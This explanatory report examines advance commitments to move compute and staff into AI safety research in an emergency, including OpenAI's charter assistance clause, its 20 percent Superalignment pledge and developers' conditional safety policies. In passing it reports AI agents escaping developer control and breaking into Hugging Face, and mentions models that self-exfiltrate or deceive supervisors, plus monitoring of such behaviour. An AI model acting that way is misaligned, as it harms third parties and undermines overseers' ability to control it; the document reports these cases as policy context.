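# Advance commitments to reallocate compute and safety resources to AI developers in a declared emergency

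## What such a commitment consists of

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and run their AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. The processing capacity of these chips is called compute, and engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. A developer splits its compute among three uses, and a chip working on one is unavailable for the other two. Customer inference runs existing models for outside users. Capability research makes models more capable, and includes training new ones. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, or easier for people to monitor and correct.

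An advance commitment to reallocate compute is a promise, made before any emergency, to move a stated amount of compute into safety research once a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. The promise can also cover staff. The emergency might be a model that has copied itself onto servers outside its developer's control, or evidence that a widely used model deceives the people who supervise it.

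Compute can move within a company, when a developer reassigns chips from its products or capability research to its safety teams. It can move between developers, for instance when one has a dangerous model to study and a rival has chips to lend. It can also come from outside the leading developers, from a government with its own supercomputers or from a cloud provider. An internal transfer needs only an order from the chief executive, but outsiders can hardly tell whether it took place. A loan between rivals needs contracts, secure facilities and perhaps permission under competition law, but the borrower will notice if the chips don't arrive.

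### The parts, and an example

Here is an invented clause for a loan between rivals. The "institute" in it is a government body that tests AI models.

> If the national AI safety institute declares that an AI system is operating outside its developer's control, Developer A will, within 72 hours, lend 10 percent of its AI chips to Developer B's safety researchers. The loan ends after 60 days or when the institute declares the emergency over, whichever comes first. Developer A pays 10 million dollars for each day it fails to supply the chips.

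| Part | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Provider (gives up the resource) | Developer A |
| Recipient | Developer B's safety researchers |
| Resource and quantity | 10 percent of Developer A's AI chips |
| Trigger | An AI system operates outside its developer's control |
| Declaring body (has authority to say that the trigger has occurred) | The national AI safety institute |
| Deadline for delivery | 72 hours |
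| Duration | 60 days |
| End condition | The institute declares the emergency over |
| Penalty | 10 million dollars a day |

An event that the institute has formally classed as meeting the trigger is a declared incident.

Even with all nine parts in place, the wording would let Developer A give less than intended. It could meet a promise of ten percent of its chips by handing over the oldest tenth. A better clause would count capacity in a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which measures any chip against Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of that is 170,000 H100-equivalents, or about 245 million chip-hours over 60 days. However, OpenAI rents most of this capacity, so a lawyer could also dispute whether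 the chips count as "its" chips.

When a company transfers compute internally, the clause has to say which activity gives it up. The choice between customer inference and capability research affects both safety and customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in customer inference. If the extra safety compute comes from customer inference, customers lose service at once and every new capability arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, capability progress slows. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each more dangerous level, but the developer also spends longer exposed to the risks of each level. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will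 release when it ends.

With Gan's baseline numbers, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more risk than the same unit taken from customers, but it can still cost more in lost services for the same reduction in risk. Which source is better depends on how much of the developer's compute customers could use after the period of rapid development. If that share is above 63.5 percent, taking compute from customers sacrifices less service for the same reduction in risk; below that, taking it from capability research does. The result also reverses if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests taking compute from capability research, although the figure also includes free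 users, internal use and some safety work. These results are not measurements, because Gan took the underlying risk judgments from another group's worked example and assumed the starting shares.

### Why anyone would promise in advance

One reason to prepare agreements in advance is speed. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not negotiate from scratch, and it recommends that governments draft agreements beforehand and keep them ready. Its example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases. Governments had a full draft amendment years before they agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016, so they could move relatively quickly once they had the will. The institute also recommends emergency powers to obtain data, temporarily restrict operations and open international channels, which would take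 effect automatically under pre-defined conditions. It concedes that even binding commitments depend on political will when the crisis comes.

The deeper reason for promising early, as that concession suggests, is that the provider's incentives change once an emergency is declared. Suppose a board puts the chance of a declared incident at 5 percent a year. When it signs, it weighs a twentieth of what it would give up in an emergency against the immediate benefits of goodwill from regulators, reassurance for its staff and, if rivals also sign, a claim on their chips if it has an emergency itself. After a declaration, it must weigh the full amount, and it has already received much of the goodwill.

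Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including 2.38 billion on serving customers, and had revenue of 16.29 billion. Ten percent of that compute for 60 days costs roughly 300 million dollars, most of which the company would owe its suppliers anyway. But if Anthropic took that entire ten percent from serving customers, and sales fell in proportion, it would lose about 2 billion dollars in revenue. The penalty in the example clause adds up to 600 million over 60 days, so a chief executive could refuse, pay it in full and still keep more than a billion dollars of that revenue.

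Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem. The plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best plan to follow when the time comes to act, even if the planner's aims have not changed and nothing unexpected has happened. The classic statement is Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not put up dams or levees there. People build anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, and the government then finds protection worth paying for. Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers often do better under rules that they cannot easily change. The section "What makes a commitment enforceable and lasting" covers how to make a compute promise hard to change.

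A binding promise may fit the actual emergency badly. Gan tested a version of this worry by modeling a regulator that fixes the split of compute before it knows how safety research works, across 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work does not also speed up capability research, the fixed split came within 0.28 percentage points of the catastrophe probability that a fully informed choice would have achieved. Where safety work does advance capability, the gap was about 7 to 11 points, which gives whoever drafts a clause a good reason to define "safety research" narrowly. A large limitation here is that Gan assumes the regulator can observe and enforce every allocation and the developer has no interests of its own, which removes the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described.

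### Moving the chips and the people

Reallocating compute within one company is fairly simple. Engineers save a checkpoint, a file that holds the model and the state of its training, and then stop the training run so that they can resume it later. They change the quotas in the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, and the safety teams' jobs start. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, so losing even a tenth of them can mean stopping the run and setting it up again. Customer inference can continue without a pause, but with fewer chips users get slower answers, tighter usage limits or rejected requests.

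Compute can be reallocated quickly. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week the chips allotted to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. A week is longer than the 72 hours in the example, but the shift was also proportionally far larger. The case also shows why a commitment has to name a recipient, since the compute went to other models and OpenAI had no rule to send it to safety research.

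Chips also differ. Engineers who have tuned a program for one family of chips generally have to adapt it before it runs well on another. Anthropic uses four families: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Its filing for a stock-market listing, quoted by Gan, nevertheless describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic also warns investors that it may end up holding infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. If Developer B works only on Nvidia hardware, it would get little use out of 60 days on somebody else's TPUs.

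Security is a serious obstacle to lending chips between companies. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. To run its own model on borrowed chips, Developer B would have to place its weights in a rival's data centre in the middle of an emergency. Developer A would worry about strangers on its network. The current trend in security makes such loans harder, because chips in highly restricted clusters are better protected from theft but less available to borrowers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up such clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments.

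Rivals already rent compute to each other on a large scale, but existing contracts could complicate an emergency loan. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to 15 billion dollars a year. That is more capacity than the example clause would move, though the deal was an ordinary commercial one. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so the notice period is longer than the 60-day loan in the example. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer that lent out rented chips would still have to pay for them, and would probably need the owner's consent to let a competitor use them.

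The borrower's staff would need accounts and would have to learn an unfamiliar scheduler, storage system and set of monitoring tools. Unless the two companies had rehearsed, chips that arrived within 72 hours could sit half idle for some time.

Extra chips may achieve little without people to design the experiments, notice when a result is wrong and decide what to try next. Gan's model doesn't include researchers, but it does assume diminishing returns. Half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent then raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. Raising it from 5 to 15 percent, the same increase as in the example clause, raises the rate by about 37 percent. A shortage of skilled staff would presumably make the returns lower than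 the model assumes.

Safety teams can also be short of compute. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by 2023, then declined the team's requests for capacity. A source told Fortune (2024) that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. A clause that moves people and chips together avoids a shortage of either. The people moved do not need to be safety specialists at the outset. When Anthropic shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in 2026, most came from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and so already knew the company's systems.

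### Who holds the compute

The most useful public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. They date from May 2026 and describe the end of 2025. Epoch says they are more tentative than its usual data.

| Organisation | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Owner or tenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, all divisions | About 5 million, perhaps 4 million of them running | Mostly owner |
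| Meta | About 2.3 million, not all of them running | Mostly owner, with some rented capacity |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly tenant |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Mostly tenant |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |
| World | About 20 million sold, perhaps 12 to 16 million running | |

Google's and Meta's totals overstate what their AI laboratories have. Google DeepMind probably uses slightly under half of Google's chips, and Meta uses much of its capacity to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Excluding chips used outside the laboratories, the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The 170,000 H100-equivalents in the example would be about 1 percent of the AI compute running worldwide.

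On these numbers, a commitment signed only by frontier developers would leave out most of the possible providers. Google is an exception among the developers because it owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and can redirect it without another company's permission. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control most of the data centers that OpenAI and Anthropic use. These three companies would have mixed interests in helping Anthropic in an emergency. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, all three sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are also investors.

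Capacity outside the leading developers is also in use. Epoch AI reports that supply is tight and that the hourly price of graphics processors rose about 30 percent in 2026. The outside share may also shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent of the world's compute between them, and their compute grew 33 percent faster each year than the world total, they would hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Few outside providers would then be left to call on, and the developers would already own or have under contract most of the compute available in an emergency.

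### The parts that real cases lack

No developer, cloud provider or government appears to have adopted a scheme with all nine parts by December 2026. The pledges made in advance tend to lack a trigger. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had a provider, a recipient, a quantity and a period of four years, but it was not tied to an emergency and carried no penalty. The broader safety agreements do not provide for transferring any resource. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four voluntary commitments, none of which reallocates compute: internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, an outside assessor and a board committee to receive the reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and proposed legislation on risk assessment,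 testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the pace of development. Those principles would restrain developers but would not by themselves oblige anyone to hand over compute.

Resources have usually moved without an advance promise. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it was putting more than 100 additional employees onto safety and security projects and delaying the training of its next model from November to January. According to Mathur, the company said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had not previously promised to move those people, and it named no condition under which it would have to do so again.

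## OpenAI's pledges to fund alignment research and to assist a rival

OpenAI has made two public promises that come close to an advance commitment. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to help a rival under a stated condition, but it named no resource or amount. The 20 percent pledge of July 2023 was for alignment research, the branch of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and it was not tied to a triggering condition. Neither promise has led to a transfer that an outsider could verify.

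### The charter's assistance clause

OpenAI published the charter, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It planned to settle the specifics in case-by-case agreements, and suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

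The leader in such a race has a reason to cut corners, because the runner-up may overtake it. If the runner-up has promised to stop competing and help, the leader can slow down and test its systems. But the promise only helps if the leader believes it. A leader that doubts OpenAI would stop will keep racing, even if OpenAI would have kept its word.

Read literally, this clause is a much bigger commitment than a 60-day loan of 10 percent of a developer's chips. A company that stopped competing would have little use for capability research, which can take half or more of its compute, and OpenAI set no limit on the amount or duration of its help. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI essay from 2023, presents the clause as a working part of the company's governance, citing it alongside a cap on shareholders' returns as a way to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome.

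OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a project was value-aligned and safety-conscious. By default the decision falls to its own executives and directors, who would be committing their company to stop competing if they said yes. They could probably always find grounds to refuse, since every leading developer has critics of its safety record. OpenAI also gave no method for estimating the chance of AGI within two years. Two well-informed forecasters can look at the same evidence and put it at 20 percent and 60 percent.

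The word "success" is ambiguous when several developers are close to building AGI. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that somebody builds it within two years, with a 30 percent chance that OpenAI is first, 30 percent that Anthropic is and 20 percent that another developer is. If "success" means being first, no rival has a better-than-even chance, so the trigger is not met, although this is the kind of race that worried OpenAI in 2018. If "success" means building AGI within two years, whether first or not, several rivals could pass the threshold at the same time, and OpenAI would have to choose which of them to assist.

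"Assisting" could mean lending chips, sending staff, sharing research or merging with the rival. It could also mean helping the rival reach AGI sooner or helping it make the system safe, and a limited number of chips can't do both. An agreement by one large developer to stop competing with another might break competition law. No rival could easily demand the help, because OpenAI signed no contract with any of them and set no penalty for breaking its pledge. The charter's declaration that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" gives no particular person an obvious right to sue.

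Standing down has also become far more expensive. According to *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owns roughly 27 percent of the company, and $300 billion from Oracle. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would presumably still owe much of that money and have far less revenue to pay it with. In 2018, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no bills of that size, so it gave up much less by making the promise.

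### Whether the clause still stands

OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the clause. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, with the clause unchanged. But the company now uses a different document to describe itself, *Our principles*, which its chief executive published in April 2026 (Altman 2026). Altman lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He does not mention the charter or a promise to assist a rival. In the closest passage, he expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

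This replaces a commitment with a prediction. OpenAI would remain a competitor during the collaboration, and Altman named no condition that would start it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside, which goes a little further than the text, since Altman did not repeal anything. In practice, though, the new principles seem to have replaced the earlier ones. In a policy agenda published that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the ones that guide its work. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he gave no reason for leaving out the assistance clause.

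Another promise tied to AGI appears to have ended in the same week. Under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology once AGI arrived. The software developer Willison (2026) reported that this provision appeared to end on 27 April, the day after Altman published the new principles. OpenAI could not drop the provision on its own, because Microsoft was a party to the agreement and had a large financial interest in its terms, but it needed nobody's consent to leave the assistance clause out of a list of principles.

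OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the trigger, and no rival appears to have claimed assistance. Critics have asked online whether the clause has any practical force, but no prominent figure seems to have made a full case that a named project qualifies. Such a case would naturally start with Altman's own forecasts. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes him as saying that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term". That term ends in January 2029, so if Altman still believed this at the end of 2026, he would be giving better-than-even odds of AGI within little more than two years.

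His forecast covers every developer, including OpenAI, so it doesn't show that any one rival has passed the threshold. Anthropic is the most plausible candidate, because it presents itself as safety-focused and competes at the frontier. Someone arguing that the clause now applies would still have to show that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, not just level with it. Even then, OpenAI could answer that the two-year figure was only an example of what a trigger "might be", and it's hard to see how anyone outside the company could win that argument.

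### How much compute the 2023 pledge covered

OpenAI's Superalignment team focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence.

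"To date" limits the promise to compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, excluding anything it bought or rented later. The promised amount is therefore fixed, and it becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the total grows. A constant share would provide more compute over time. Gan notes that the 5 percent safety share in his model provides twice as much compute after six months.

The phrase "over the next four years" is less clear. One of Jeremy Kahn's sources told him that OpenAI never gave the team a way to calculate the 20 percent. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) lists some possibilities: 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

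To see how much these differ, suppose for illustration that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and that its total then tripled annually, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table gives the compute owed as a percentage of OpenAI's total in each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of the starting compute, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
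| A fifth of the starting compute, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first row comes to 80 units over the whole period, and the second and third rows to 20 units each. The last row comes to 800 units, but it ignores the words "secured to date". Many people nevertheless understood the pledge that way. Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14*, published that month, described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Under these assumptions, OpenAI got credit for promising up to 40 times more compute than its wording strictly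 required.

The same growth rate gives a rough estimate of how many chips OpenAI pledged. If its total had tripled each year until it reached 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would have had about 110,000 in July 2023. A fifth of that is 22,000, or 1.3 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025. The real number could be higher, because "secured" might also cover chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received.

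It is also unclear who was to receive the compute. OpenAI introduced the Superalignment team and the 20 percent in the same sentence and said the compute was for "this effort". Later in the announcement, it dedicated the compute to solving "the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. The announcement therefore never gave the Superalignment team an exclusive claim to the compute. It did describe the new work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

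### What the team received

Kahn reported that OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter and that the Superalignment team's regular allocation was far below the promised level. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people and all anonymous, agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

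In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a director, voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. Most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever then left the board. He formally remained an employee until May 2024 but did not return to work, and he had no role in directing the team, according to people familiar with it.

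Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after these events. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share of compute. Another source disputed the importance of the board crisis and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The team still published one substantial paper in December 2023, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

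OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike publicly explained his own resignation on 17 May. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work. OpenAI then disbanded the team ten months into its planned four-year project and reassigned its members, about 25 people, within the company.

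Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to raise its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing more than theoretical methods for controlling much more powerful ones. OpenAI had pledged the compute for research on those future systems. A change in research strategy would have reduced the team's priority even without a quarrel between its leaders and Altman.

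Two months later five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if so, what steps it was taking. If not, they asked what percentage it was devoting to safety research. Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) described the pledge as 20 percent of the company's computing resources, omitting the words "secured to date". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI continued to uphold the pledge, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He gave no figure for what OpenAI had devoted to it.

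Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Altman's post of 1 August, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, likewise described the promise as "at least 20%" for "safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon was right that the 2023 announcement did not reserve all the compute for a single team. But OpenAI had promised it to superintelligence alignment, and "safety efforts" would also include testing ChatGPT for harmful answers. If that work counts, OpenAI can meet the pledge with compute it would have needed anyway to sell its products.

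### Oversight since the 2025 restructuring

For most of this period a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, but the November crisis showed that the board had little real control when employees sided with the chief executive. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as returns. It also removed the limit on investors' returns, a cap it had once cited alongside the assistance clause. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a minority stake in the corporation and appoints its directors.

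The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits in their states, accepted the restructuring on conditions. One condition gives a Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board the power to require safeguards and to stop the release of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that can take up safety decisions and a committee that oversees those decisions.

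The committee's power to stop a launch is a stronger check on releases than anything OpenAI had in 2023, but it probably changes little for the two promises. It does not give a research team chips, and nobody appears to have asked the committee to audit the 20 percent pledge or decide when a rival deserves assistance. OpenAI's mission statement has also become less useful for holding the company to a safety promise. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal of the word "safely" with the move to a for-profit structure.

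The safety teams may have lost more of their day-to-day influence over compute. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after sixteen months, and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* cites a report by The Information that safety now comes under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Both are minor secondary sources. If The Information's report is right, the executive who hears a safety team's request for chips also runs the research that competes for them.

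California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, accused the company of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety. The case concerns incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its AI agents, and ITPro does not connect it with either promise. The suit shows that a state official is willing to sue the company over safety, though no senator, rival or former employee has sued over the missing compute.

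Outside evaluators might eventually provide the information that the senators could not get. In September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI described the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi criticised the company for not mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. The assignments that ITPro describes cover alignment, monitoring and the internals of models, but do not include an audit of how OpenAI divides its compute.

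In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference here means running a model, including during training and tests. The figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's old pledge, but Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that it does not mean 20 percent of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If monitored activity took up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would use another 2 percent.

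Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour also isn't research, since OpenAI would need to do it to run them safely even if it did no alignment research. The monitoring system would hardly count under the 2023 announcement, but it would fit within the "safety efforts across the entire company" that Altman described in 2024. OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of its compute that goes to alignment research, in 2023 or since. It has funded outside researchers, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that some alignment work needs frontier models and significant compute, which independent researchers often lack. The missing internal figure matters more because few others can do that work.

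### Wording, people and missing figures

The assistance clause has failed mostly because of its wording. It did not specify who would judge whether it applied, what assistance OpenAI would give or what the final trigger would be. OpenAI left these terms to future agreements and never announced any. This made the clause useless regardless of who led the company. Even a new chief executive who sincerely wanted to honour it would have to invent most of the terms in the middle of a race, while investors and creditors objected.

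Both causes mattered for the 20 percent pledge, but the wording seems to have come first. Only one source said that the shortage predated November 2023, but the Superalignment team had no delivery schedule from the start, and OpenAI reopened its budget every quarter. A better pledge would have promised the team a stated number of chip-hours each quarter and required OpenAI to publish the total, which would have made McGrew's first refusal a visible breach. Instead the team depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues, and when he lost it, the team had nothing in writing to rely on.

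Better wording of the pledge might not have prevented the damage caused by staff departures. By May 2024 the team had lost both of its leaders, and at least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months. Guaranteed chips would have been much less useful without these people. OpenAI could also have cancelled a well-drafted promise if nobody outside the company had the right to enforce it.

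The press accounts warrant caution because the sources who described the refusals were anonymous, and several were close to the team that wanted the compute. Chips were scarce across the industry in 2023 and 2024, and no public figures show how often OpenAI turned down flex requests from other teams. If it refused nearly everyone, the refusals would look less like a decision against safety. On the other hand, OpenAI's separation agreements then threatened departing employees with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and would change it, but the threat probably kept some people with relevant knowledge quiet.

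It is also impossible to say whether OpenAI has broken the pledge as written. The four years run until July 2027, and the third reading in the table lets OpenAI deliver most of the compute at the end. With total compute tripling every year, OpenAI could deliver all 80 units of the most generous fixed reading with 3 percent of its compute in the fourth year, or the 20 units of the narrower readings with less than 1 percent. It may already have done so without outsiders noticing, particularly if it counts every kind of safety work. That would not have helped the Superalignment team, which needed the chips in 2023 and 2024.

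## Conditional promises in developers' safety policies

Most leading AI developers publish a policy on severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. These policies rely on if-then commitments, under which a developer will delay building or releasing a model that reaches a stated capability until stated safeguards are in place. Unlike OpenAI's two pledges, these commitments have triggers that can be tested for. However, they do not appear to promise anyone a stated amount of compute or staff. Developers can also easily revise them, and Anthropic rewrote one of the best-known policies in February 2026.

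### From a test to a safeguard

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of conditional promises in 2023. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives an example about advice on weapons. The developer first chooses a capability to watch for, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here, a model reaches the tripwire when it can give a malicious user a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

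Ideally, a developer would recruit people without relevant expertise, give some of them the model and the rest only textbooks and search engines, and see who managed to release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. They can set participants similar laboratory tasks with a less dangerous organism, or ask the model biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised similar questions and might still be a poor guide in a laboratory. A developer can allow for this with a buffer, acting once the tests suggest the tripwire is near.

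The developer then has to meet two requirements. It can offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. To check the first requirement, a red team attacks the safeguards, and the developer accepts them only if the attacks fail. A developer that can't meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

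In Karnofsky's example, the developer decides how many people and chips to assign to the safeguards. The promise can still move resources indirectly, because a company that can't sell its model until the safeguards work has a good reason to fund them. He quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its safety and security teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready in time. But this pressure works only if the company believes it would really have to stop.

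### What the published policies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, identified nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting. Moving compute or staff is not among them. The table includes some of the wording METR quotes and shows whether METR found conditions for halting.

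| Developer | Wording on thresholds | Halts deployment | Halts development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Models may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures" | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | "we will stop development", if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Risk levels inform "decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | Yes | Yes |
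| Amazon | "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | Yes | No |
| xAI | Thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Yes | No |

Meta's wording is the firmest of these and xAI's is the weakest, since "may" doesn't oblige xAI to do anything. Some of the halting conditions also let the developer avoid halting. Google DeepMind's 2024 version, which Karnofsky quotes, allowed it to "implement additional protocols" instead of pausing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

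The closest thing to a resource promise is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to "resource and complete" ambitious security projects once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. It also makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy as a whole. Neither provision gives a number, so even a small team could satisfy the wording. Neither sets a compute floor, the minimum share of compute that some proposals from 2026 would require.

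Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for using 1 percent of compute on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Anthropic replaced this with a more general requirement in October 2024, saying that specific testing methods go out of date. The figure covered testing, not safety research in general, but it was the sort of number an outsider could have checked.

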